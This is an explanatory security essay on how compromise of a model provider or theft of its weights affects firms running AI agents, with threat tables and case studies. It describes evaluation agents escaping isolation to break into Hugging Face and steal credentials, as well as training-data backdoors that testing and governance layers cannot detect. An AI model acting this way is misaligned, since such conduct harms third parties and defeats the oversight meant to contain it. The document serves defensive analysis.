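# Model-Provider Compromise and Weight Theft: What Agent Governance Cannot See and What to Check at the Provider

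## From model weights to an agent's action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as looking up a record or making a payment. Many organisations that run agents do not train the model themselves but buy access from a model provider, which serves the model to customers and may not have trained it either. These organisations control the agent with their own software, which checks each action against a policy before it happens. That software works on whatever the provider returns. An intruder at the provider could alter the model's outputs, read the data that customers send, or copy the model itself, and the customer would have little direct view of any of this. Anyone securing such a deployment therefore needs to know where the customer's control ends and what the customer can verify beyond that point.

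A model's weights are a very large set of numbers learned in training. Together with the code that runs them, they determine what the model outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a neural network, which training adjusts repeatedly. Inference is running the trained model on an input to produce an output. Ordinary inference reads the weights without changing them, so a provider can use one set to serve every customer.

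The same glossary distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components. A customer always deals with a system. The provider's serving software, its settings and any instructions it adds to the input affect the answer, so two providers could return different answers from identical weights.

### A payments agent and its limits

Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent may pay only approved suppliers, up to 10,000 euros a payment and 50,000 euros a day. An outside provider serves the agent's model. The firm itself keeps the supplier list, the credentials for its bank account and the software that enforces the limits.

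That software is a runtime governance layer, which runs on the customer's side and checks an agent's actions against policy before they are carried out. It can allow an action, refuse it or ask for a person's approval. Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents provides for the same three outcomes. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) limits the scope of such a layer to what the agent does and excludes the model's behaviour.

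The layer needs only the proposed payment to apply the limit of 10,000 euros, but to apply the daily limit it also needs to know what the agent has already paid that day. Tallam points out that typical policy engines decide each request independently of earlier ones, and Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes such a stateless engine. The firm therefore has to keep a running total in its own ledger and supply it with every check. Because a model can propose several payments at once, the firm also has to add each approved payment to the total before checking the next. Suppose the agent has paid 45,000 euros by noon and the model then proposes two payments of 4,000 euros each. Either one would bring the total to 49,000 euros, which is within the daily limit, but both together would bring it to 53,000, which exceeds it.

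### One invoice, from request to payment

An invoice for 9,400 euros arrives from an approved supplier. The agent's software sends the model a request containing the firm's standing instructions, the text of the invoice and a list of tools. Tools are operations that the firm's software can perform, which here might include looking up a supplier and paying one. Each tool's definition gives its name, a description and the arguments it needs. According to OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling*, these definitions are part of the model's input, and OpenAI bills for them as such. The provider therefore receives the names and purposes of the firm's tools as well as the invoice.

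The model does not receive the code behind its tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, explains that the model gets a tool's definition and the results the customer returns, but never the implementation. The bank credentials can therefore stay inside the firm, and so can the exact spending rules, unless somebody has written those rules into the standing instructions.

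The request next passes through a gateway, a server that collects requests from the firm's agents, attaches the credential the provider expects and sends them on. Many firms would also log requests here, which gives them their own record of what they sent and what came back. The request then travels to the provider over an encrypted connection, which protects it from outsiders on the way. The encryption ends at the provider because, in ordinary serving, the provider's servers need readable text to compute on.

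The provider's software checks the credential and passes the request to a machine that has the weights in memory. That machine splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words). It uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete. This process produces only text and does not access the firm's bank account. In this case the text has a fixed structure: the name of the payment tool, the supplier's number and the amount of 9,400 euros.

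This structured text is a tool call, and the firm receives it as a proposal. The governance layer reads the arguments, confirms that the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within both limits, and allows the call. The firm's own code instructs the bank only after that. If the model had proposed 94,000 euros, the layer would have refused, and the code could have reported the refusal to the model as the tool's result. The layer should ignore any assurance from the model that a payment is safe or that a manager has approved it. *AGATE* (2026), a design for defending agents at run time, adopts this rule and accepts approvals only through a separate channel.

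After the payment, as Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the process, the customer's software sends a second request with the earlier messages, the tool call and its result, and the model either proposes another call or writes a final answer. Paying one invoice therefore takes at least two requests to the provider, or three if the agent looks up the supplier first. Each request contains the conversation so far, including any tool results.

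The customer executes the call, except when the tool is one that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search or code execution. These tools have usually finished by the time the customer receives the response, which lists what ran, so a check on the customer's side comes too late to prevent anything. The firm can avoid this problem by leaving such tools switched off for the payments agent, so that every action the agent proposes has to reach the firm's own systems before it happens.

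### Who controls which step

The provider boundary is the point where the customer's control ends and the provider's begins. For the payments agent, it lies just outside the gateway. The firm controls everything up to that point and everything after the response returns. If another company runs the gateway, the boundary that matters to the firm moves inwards, because that company can read and alter traffic in both directions.

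More than one organisation may be involved on the provider's side. The developer trains the model, and a cloud operator may serve it. The division of work depends on the exact product. For example, customers can reach Anthropic's models through an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account in two ways. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates the serving software, while AWS handles sign-in, access control and billing. The machines may still be Amazon's, since Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run inference and to store prompts and outputs. The second is Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operates itself.

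In the Bedrock case, the developer, the operator and the customer are three separate parties. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model to AWS, and the Bedrock team copies the developer's inference and training software into accounts that the team owns, one for each developer in each region. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's replies. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic staff cannot reach the inference infrastructure. The tools that Anthropic would otherwise run on its own servers are not available through this route, so the exception described above does not apply.

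| Step | Developer serves the model | Cloud operator serves the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool definitions, gateway | Customer | Customer |
| Sign-in and billing | Developer, or a cloud operator if the customer buys through one | Cloud operator |
| Training of the weights | Developer | Developer |
| Weights in use | Developer | Cloud operator, from the developer's delivery |
| Serving software in operation | Developer, possibly on rented machines | Cloud operator, running the developer's code |
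| Policy check and payment | Customer | Customer |

Because of this split, someone who breaks into the developer after a delivery cannot, on this description, reach the copy that AWS is running or read the firm's invoices there. If someone altered the weights before the delivery, however, AWS would receive the altered version. The split also means that a thief could steal the weights from either the developer or AWS.

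Even when the developer cannot read the prompts, other people may be able to. AWS's *Data retention* states that for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic requires such review as a condition of access. AWS does not pass the material on to Anthropic. A firm that sends supplier invoices to either model should assume that AWS reviewers may read them.

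All of this is based on what the companies write about themselves. A customer cannot tell from a plausible answer which machine or weights produced it. To avoid relying on the provider's word alone, the customer needs evidence that someone outside the provider can check.

### Digests, signatures, signing keys and attestation

A digest is a short value computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Its digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A firm that downloads a model of several hundred gigabytes can compute the digest of its copy and compare it with the publisher's value. In principle two files could share a digest, but nobody knows a practical way to produce such a pair for SHA-256. The check is weak if the firm takes the publisher's value from the same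 website as the file, because an intruder who controls the website can replace both.

A digital signature addresses that weakness by tying the file to its publisher. The publisher computes a digest of the file and combines it with a secret number so that anyone with the matching public number can check the result. If a supplier signs a notice of its new bank account and somebody changes one digit of the account number on the way, the firm's check fails. The same procedure works for a file of weights. NIST's *digital signature* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists proof of origin and integrity among the services that a signature provides but expressly leaves out confidentiality, so signing weights does not stop a thief from reading or running them.

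The secret number is the signing key, and anyone who has it can sign. According to NIST's *non-repudiation* entry, a third party can verify that data came from the entity in possession of the private key. If an administrator at the publisher copies the key, alters the weights and signs the altered file, the firm's check still succeeds because the signature is mathematically valid. Whether the firm can trust a signed file therefore depends on who can use the key and whether the publisher would notice if somebody else used it.

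A customer who buys inference over a network usually never receives the file, so neither a digest nor a signature helps much. Attestation is meant for that case. It is a hardware-signed statement of what software a machine has loaded and, if the model is also measured, which model. The hardware takes digests of the software as it loads and signs them with a key that the machine's operator should be unable to extract. Before the gateway releases the invoice, it could request this statement from the provider's machine and compare the digest of the serving software with that of a version that outside experts have reviewed. If the two differ, the gateway would withhold the invoice.

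The words "where measured" matter because a statement that covers only the serving software does not show which weights that software loaded. A match, whether of a file or of a running machine, shows only that the two things compared are the same. If somebody planted a fault in the weights before the publisher first computed their digest, every later comparison will still succeed.

### Compromise and theft

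Provider compromise means that an unauthorised party, or an insider acting without authority, controls or alters the provider's weights, serving software, settings or keys. The term is wider than tampering, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines to secret interference with a system's development. Compromise changes what the customer receives or who can read what it sends. An altered model might propose paying the 9,400 euro invoice a second time. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, so a governance layer that checks only the supplier and the two limits allows it. The daily limit still caps what the agent can pay out in this way at 50,000 euros a day. An intruder might instead change only a log setting, so that copies of the firm's prompts go elsewhere. The proposed payments would remain correct, and the limits would not stop the prompts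 from leaking.

A compromise can also affect several of a customer's safeguards at once. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, explicitly assumes that nobody has altered the provider's weights so that an attacker can trigger biased outputs. If that assumption is false, every agent that uses the affected model is compromised, including agents that check the others. If the payments firm uses the same model for a second agent that reviews each proposed payment, the review adds little protection against this danger.

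Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of model weights. The original stays in place, so the customer sees no change. The payments agent gets the same answers it would have got without the theft, the digests match and the signatures remain valid. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the public release of weights, observes that people who have a model's weights can reuse, modify or adapt it. A thief gains the same freedom without the developer's consent. This affects the firm indirectly, because the thief can study the copy at leisure, for instance to find wording in an invoice that misleads the model.

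The two threats call for different evidence, but one intrusion can involve both. An intruder with permission to change the stored weights can often copy them too, though read-only permission doesn't allow changes. When a provider reports that someone has stolen its weights, the firm should ask whether the intruder could also change them, and the provider should be able to show how it knows.

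## Listing the ways a provider or its weights can be compromised

A threat model is a written list of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and how much harm it would do. For an agent that runs on someone else's model, a practical way to write one is to trace the request's path from the firm to the provider and back, and the model's path from its training data to the provider's servers. At every place that stores or handles either one, the writer asks what an intruder could read and what they could change.

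Security engineers sort the resulting losses into confidentiality (somebody reads what should be private), integrity (somebody changes something without permission) and availability (the service fails when the customer needs it). The table below covers both customers who buy inference and those who download models.

| Point of attack | By reading, an attacker gets | By writing, an attacker can | Customer loses |
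|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Any records the customer supplied for training | Plant behaviour that training then puts into the weights | Integrity; confidentiality of supplied records |
| Stored weights | A copy of the model | Alter or delete the model | Integrity or availability; nothing at first from a copy |
| Model hub | Private models and datasets | Replace a model, or add code that runs when a customer loads it | Integrity; confidentiality of private files |
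| Serving software | Prompts and answers in readable form | Change or block answers, for everyone or for one customer | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| System prompt and settings | The provider's instructions to the model | Steer answers, switch off filters, send logs elsewhere | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Routing between models | Which customers use which models | Send requests to a weaker or altered model, or nowhere | Integrity, availability |
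| Gateway | Prompts, answers and credentials | Change or stop traffic in both directions | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Logs | Stored prompts and answers | Erase the traces of an intrusion | Confidentiality; evidence needed later |
| Keys | Whatever the key unlocks | Log in, or sign files, as somebody else | Depends on the key |

An attacker who writes to the training data can act months before the customer's first request and doesn't need to break into the provider's servers. The likely aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors in experiments.

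A model hub is a website where publishers share model files, and Hugging Face runs the best-known one. Loading a model from a hub is risky because it can also run code that came with the model. Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which has roughly seven million downloads a month, includes a check meant to stop unreviewed code from running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the security company Zafran found ways for a crafted model repository to get past this check. Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May 2026. A firm that loaded such a repository with an older version of the library could have lost control of the machine, even if the weights were sound.

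The system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before each user's input. Changing it requires no training and doesn't change the weights, so their digest still matches. Routing determines which model answers a request. Interfering with it can cause model substitution, in which the customer receives a different model, or an altered version, under the name it requested.

Keys have their own row because one key can make several of the other compromises possible. In 2024 Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored with Spaces, its service for sharing AI applications (Gülen, 2024, *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked*). If such a secret is a customer's access key for a model provider, the thief can send requests in the customer's name and at the customer's expense.

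### Who the attackers might be

Criminals usually want money, and they can get it quickly by using or selling a stolen credential. Software that many firms install is an attractive target for them because one successful attack yields many victims. States may want the weights or the prompts of particular customers, and they can wait a long time to get them. The research organisation RAND puts states at the top of the scale of attackers it uses to grade how well developers protect their weights.

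An insider already has access, so the most important control is a rule, enforced by software, that a second person must approve changes.

A provider can also act against its customers, for example by serving a cheaper model than the one they pay for or by keeping prompts longer than the contract allows. Nobody has broken in, so this falls outside the definition of provider compromise, but the customer loses the same things. The provider's logs and assurances are least reliable in this case.

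AI agents acting without authorisation have belonged on the list since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent may attack a provider to finish an unrelated task, without any person choosing the provider as a target. A provider that considers only who would want to harm it will underestimate this risk.

### Grok's system prompt, 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and one version of it answers posts on the social network X. Somebody changed that version's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement quoted in part in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee. xAI had a procedure for reviewing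 such changes but admitted that the procedure "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

Users could see the effect at once because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. One user asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Within a few hours, the bot's replies no longer mentioned the subject, and someone had deleted many of the earlier ones. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before publishing its explanation late on 15 May. After the deletions, anyone who wanted to study the affected answers needed their own copy, which is one reason for a firm to log responses at its gateway.

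This was an insider attack on integrity, and it was easy to notice because it was crude. An earlier, subtler change came in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved edit to the prompt. An answer that omits a source looks normal unless the reader knows what is missing. A prompt that told a payments model to treat one approved supplier's duplicate invoices as new would be just as hard to spot from any single answer.

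Grok's own explanation of the change was unreliable. When asked why it kept returning to the topic, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to, SpaceDaily reported. There was such an instruction, but xAI said the company had not authorised it. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that two months later Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive. Outsiders could not have determined from Grok's answers alone whether anybody had approved that directive.

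xAI promised further checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also posted the system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as The Decoder (2025) noted. Publication lets outsiders compare versions, but they still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. xAI's statement concerned the bot on X, so a firm using a Grok model by another route would have had to ask xAI whether anybody could change its prompt in the same way.

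### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that gives a firm's agents one interface to many providers' models. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, state in *Security Townhall Updates* that version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after.

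FutureSearch, the company that first reported the release to PyPI, found that the malicious code stole credentials and tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that run a firm's software under common management (*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026). FutureSearch discovered the code partly by luck. According to the security firm Integrity360, a mistake in the malware caused it to copy itself until it crashed a FutureSearch machine at about 11:48. Without that mistake, the theft could have continued unnoticed for longer.

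Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff say PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Integrity360 dates the quarantine to 13:38, almost three hours after the first release at 10:39. Forty minutes from that release would end at 11:19, before the crash that led to the discovery, so the two timelines can't both be right. A firm deciding whether it was exposed should use the longer period.

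The attackers also interfered with the public warning. FutureSearch saw hundreds of bots flood the GitHub discussion of the problem, and at 13:03 it noted that the owner's account had closed the report as "not planned". Integrity360 attributes the closure to attackers using maintainers' accounts. A customer who checked the project's page during those hours could have concluded that there was no problem.

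The maintainers suspect that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran when building releases. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from a Turkish university, reproduces their summary. On the same day, Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, told a security mailing list that the attackers appeared to have used the Trivy compromise to reach other packages. If the maintainers are right, the customer's exposure began two suppliers away, with a tool the customer may never have heard of.

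None of this required compromising a model provider. The model's answers could have stayed correct throughout, and a governance layer that checked only proposed payments would have had nothing to refuse. A customer could have seen a new package version on its own machines and unexpected outgoing connections. Comparing the file's digest with PyPI's value would not have helped, because PyPI was distributing the malicious files. The maintainers' official Docker image, a packaged copy of the software, avoided the malicious releases because its dependency versions had been fixed in advance.

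Customers could check afterwards, with some confidence, whether they were affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the two malicious versions by number. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) added SHA-256 digests for audited releases on 27 March and announced a clean version three days later. A firm that had run either malicious version still had to replace every credential the software could have read, because deleting the package does not recover what it has already sent out.

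### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 identifies two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy in a more restricted form, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment, but from 8 July they reached the internet through a flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages, and some of them searched Hugging Face for the benchmark's solutions.

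OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to review the agents' behaviour. The reviewers counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets to process them. Early on 11 July the agents uploaded a dataset that caused one of these servers to return its own credentials, and by that afternoon they were running commands there. Over the weekend they ran code on 41 of these production workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still obtained one object containing 136 keys, as Dubach reports in *The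 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself when a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security signals raised the alarm, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company cut off access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents first got in, and told the public on 16 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

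OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but said it could continue. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the package server. They rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after a further alert and a conversation with Hugging Face about stolen credentials. This was nine days after the first entry and four days after the victim's public notice.

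Most Hugging Face customers could see no sign of the intrusion before 16 July. Only those whose access tokens the agents had used might have found unfamiliar activity on their accounts. OpenAI, also a customer, was still unaware of its own part in the intrusion when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

### Whether the agents altered hosted models

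The available evidence suggests that they did not, though it is weaker than a direct check of the files. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described its container images and published packages as "verified clean", but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and Spaces. It did not explain there how it had checked the models.

Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company now says more firmly that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the benchmark, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. Investigators had recovered the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base,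 and they matched about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's own records. This method can't rule out an action that neither set of logs captured.

OpenAI's report supports the same conclusion, since it describes no change to a hosted model. It says agents changed a private source-code repository and proposed that change for adoption, but somebody closed the proposal before anything reached production. However, agents also repurposed a public dataset repository to hold private data they had taken, and OpenAI does not identify the repository's owner. If the agents controlled the account, this is consistent with Hugging Face's statement that it found no tampering with public datasets, but it is harder to reconcile if the repository belonged to an uninvolved user.

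Dubach points out that Hugging Face's finding of no database writes applies only to the machines it examined, and that the agents obtained write permissions even though no unauthorised software shipped. OpenAI describes a forged access token, made with Hugging Face's own signing material, that let an agent download a private file. Customers should ask whether the same material could have authorised changes to files. A customer with a copy of a model from before 11 July could check for changes without relying on anyone's logs by comparing the copy's digest with that of the same version on the hub today.

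The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, which matters more to a customer who buys inference from OpenAI. On 19 July they gained control of a cluster and read 956 secrets from the company's credential store. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data, product functionality or availability, but this assurance does not mention weights. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood review adds little support on this point because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

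### The payments agent's threat model

The agent at the firm that pays invoices has a daily limit of 50,000 euros, so an attacker who controls the model's output can cause at most that much in payments for each day that nobody notices. The agents' activity inside Hugging Face fell on three calendar days, and the public notice came on the sixth. An equally long compromise could cost this firm up to 150,000 euros before the provider cut off the intruder, and up to 300,000 if an altered model stayed in service until customers heard about it.

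These amounts are the most that could leave the account. If the firm takes account numbers from its own supplier list, the money goes to real suppliers and the firm may recover most of it. An attacker then profits only by controlling or colluding with one of those suppliers.

The ranking below starts with the largest possible payment loss. If two rows have the same daily limit, the one that exposes more invoices ranks higher. If they are still tied, the one where an attacker could act sooner ranks higher.

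| Rank | Point of attack | Most the firm could lose | What the firm might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway | The whole bank balance if the bank credentials are within reach; all invoices sent | A new package version or an unexpected outgoing connection |
| 2 | Keys | 50,000 euros a day and all invoices, if the key opens the provider's systems | Unfamiliar usage, if the thief has the firm's own key |
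| 3 | Serving software | 50,000 euros a day and all invoices sent | Odd proposals; nothing if the intruder only reads |
| 4 | System prompt and settings | 50,000 euros a day; invoices too if a setting redirects logs | A sudden change in proposals |
| 5 | Stored weights | 50,000 euros a day if altered; nothing at first if copied | Odd proposals; nothing after a copy |
| 6 | Routing between models | 50,000 euros a day, though late or mistaken payments are likelier | A change in speed, style or error rate |
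| 7 | Training data | 50,000 euros on any day when an invoice contains the trigger | Probably nothing until then |
| 8 | Logs | Invoices and prices for as long as the provider keeps them | Nothing |
| 9 | Model hub | Nothing directly, because the firm downloads no models | Nothing |

The gateway comes first because the spending limits apply only to payments that pass through the governance layer. Malware like that in the LiteLLM releases could steal the bank credentials and make payments without using the agent. If the firm keeps those credentials on a separate machine that the gateway cannot reach, the gateway's worst case falls to 50,000 euros a day plus the invoices, the same as for the serving software.

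Other firms will rank these differently. A law firm whose agent only summarises documents has no payments to lose and would put logs near the top. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines would move the model hub up from last place, since a malicious repository could run code beside its other systems. The ranking leaves out likelihood because three incidents are too few to show how often any of these attacks happens, though they give some idea of how hard each is to carry out. One employee made the Grok change by getting round a review, so the firm may reasonably ask its provider about control of prompts before it asks about training data.

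## What a runtime governance layer can and cannot see

A runtime governance layer has almost no way to detect that somebody has altered a provider's model or copied its weights. It can still block a payment that breaks the firm's limits, whatever led the model to propose it. Agent governance therefore cannot address the compromise itself, but it can limit some of the damage.

### The information that reaches the layer

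When the payments agent handles an invoice, the firm's software can give the governance layer everything it sent to the provider and everything it got back.

| Information | Who produces it | What it shows about the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, tool definitions, tool results | The firm | Nothing |
| Text of the answer | The provider's machines | What the service returned, but not which weights produced it |
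| Proposed payment | The provider's machines, as part of the answer | Only whether this payment fits the firm's rules |
| Model's name and count of tokens used | The provider's software | What the provider states |
| Response time | The firm's own clock | A large change may mean a different model, or just a busy day |

Only the model's name appears to identify what produced the answer, and the provider's serving software writes that name into a field of the response. If an intruder substitutes another model and leaves that field unchanged, the firm's log will show the approved name for every request. A rule that accepts only approved models still catches an agent configured to request an unapproved model, but it cannot catch a provider that serves a different model under the approved name. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help either, because the reply is more generated text from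 the same source.

The encrypted connection gives no evidence about the model. It uses Transport Layer Security (TLS). When the firm's gateway connects, the server presents a certificate in which an organisation the gateway is configured to trust confirms that a public key belongs to the provider's domain name. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two machines agree on temporary keys for encrypting the traffic. These steps show only that the server is entitled to use the provider's name and that nobody on the way can read or change the messages.

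Nothing in that exchange refers to the weights. The server at the other end of the encrypted connection may not be the machine that runs the model. If an intruder replaces the weights, the server still presents the same certificate and the gateway connects as usual.

### What existing designs leave out

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit is a useful test case because Microsoft documents its limits. *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as "Action Governance, Not Reasoning Governance". The toolkit checks tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents. It does not check whether the content an agent passes to a permitted tool is true, or whether a series of permitted actions together does harm. In Microsoft's example, an agent with permission to read a database and send chat messages could post the customer list to a public channel. An altered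 model could do the same, and the toolkit would allow each step.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* does not warn users about provider compromise, though a toolkit can warn about threats it leaves to others. It draws four trust boundaries, between people and agents, between one agent and another, between agents and tools, and between agents and the systems that build and deploy them, but none between the agent and the company that serves its model. It also lists residual risks that remain when the toolkit is in use, such as badly written policies and people who approve actions in a hurry. Neither the May nor the June 2026 version includes provider compromise in that list, so a security team that uses it as a checklist will miss this risk.

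The threat model does list one mitigation, provenance tracking, which records where models, data and software packages came from. In April 2026, Microsoft compared the toolkit with a list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and rated supply-chain risk "Covered" because of these records. By June, the threat model pointed to a newer comparison in which Microsoft rated the same risk "Partial". Microsoft credited the toolkit with limiting agents to a fixed set of tools but noted that it lacked a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components.

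The lower rating is fairer for a customer that buys inference. The payments firm can record which model it uses and who trained it, but it gets those facts from the provider, and recording them does not verify them.

Microsoft's launch post for the toolkit (2026) lists a component that puts a question to several models and takes the majority answer, as a defence against false information planted in an agent's memory. The component could also help against an altered model. If three providers served three unrelated models, the two sound ones could outvote the altered one. The vote would offer little protection if all three models ran at the same provider.

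Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment covering releases up to version 4.1.0, reports new policy conditions based on time and cost. It still classes the software as a public preview and still notes that it governs only actions. It also reports that independent testers published 15 ways around the toolkit's enforcement, which could make a spending limit ineffective.

Tallam's five-plane architecture, which is a design rather than a product, puts "model integrity and alignment" out of scope. The paper's explanation of that phrase covers whether a model is accurate, well behaved or open to manipulation, but not whether its weights have been altered. Its threat model includes dishonest users, compromised tools and insiders, but not a compromised model provider. Tallam considered adding a separate layer for the model and decided against it, reasoning that the model's behaviour is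 an input to governance. Hardware attestation is also out of scope. The architecture can use attestation results but doesn't produce them.

Despite these exclusions, Tallam states that the architecture still blocks a forbidden action when the model proposes one, whether the model is mistaken or sabotaged. The design also keeps a history of the session, so an agent that has read confidential material can lose permission to send anything outside the company. That would stop the action in the customer-list example, which the Microsoft toolkit would allow. The architecture cannot stop an inaccurate summary, because a summary involves no action to refuse.

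PhronEdge's *Threat Model* is the most direct. It tells customers of the company's governance product that if their model provider is compromised, the content passing between agent and model is outside PhronEdge's trust boundary. It advises them to use the provider's TLS, authentication and private networking, but these protect the connection to the provider and do little once an intruder is inside the provider. PhronEdge also claims to block models that aren't on a permitted list, but it shares the details of its detection methods only with registered customers. A buyer should ask whether the product checks anything beyond the model's name.

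Some layers use their own language model to judge each action, and that model could be compromised too. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate for tool calls that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The paper treats the agent as the attacker and includes the case where somebody has poisoned its training data, so an altered model is within scope as long as it acts through tools. But the gate uses a second model to classify each call as safe or dangerous, and the paper excludes the case where that second model is maliciously trained.

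The exclusion matters because the gate depends heavily on this second model. Son measured the gate's performance on 101 test prompts with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses dangerous calls or raises false alarms. The score dropped from 0.789 to 0.357 without the model's judgement. A firm that adopts such a gate needs to check the origin of two models, although a fixed rule such as the 10,000 euro limit works without a model.

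### How rarely an altered model needs to misbehave

A customer might hope to notice an altered model by using it for long enough. Suppose each request has an independent chance e of getting a different answer from the altered model than from the original. The chance that n requests in a row show no difference is (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one different answer is 1 − (1 − e)^n.

If e is one in a million, that chance is 9.5% after 100,000 requests and 95% after 3 million. When e is small, the chance reaches 95% after about 3/e requests.

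These numbers are very large for the payments firm. If it handles 20 invoices on each of 250 working days and each invoice takes three requests, it makes 15,000 requests a year. At that rate, it would need almost seven years to reach 100,000 requests and 200 years to reach 3 million.

The governance layer reacts to a different answer only if that answer breaks a rule. If one different answer in ten does, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − e/10)^n, shown in the last column.

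| Requests | Chance of a difference, e = 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a difference, e = 1 in a million | Chance of a refusal, e = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (one year) | 77.7% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 3,000,000 | over 99.9% | 95.0% | 25.9% |

Even the last column can overstate the chance of a refusal. An attacker who knows the firm's limits, or guesses that a round number such as 10,000 euros is one of them, can make every false payment comply, which reduces that chance to zero. Unaltered models also propose forbidden payments by mistake. If one does so once in 1,000 requests, the layer will refuse about 3,000 payments over 3 million requests. The alteration would add fewer than one refusal on average, and nothing would distinguish it from the others.

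The formula assumes that the differences fall at random, which suits a careless alteration or a cheaper model that makes occasional errors. It does not suit a backdoor, because whoever holds the trigger decides when the differences appear. For the firm, the share e is then zero on every ordinary day and close to one on the day an invoice arrives with the trigger in it, so no amount of earlier ordinary traffic would have given a warning.

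### A proof that testing can fail

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some kinds of model can be given undetectable backdoors.

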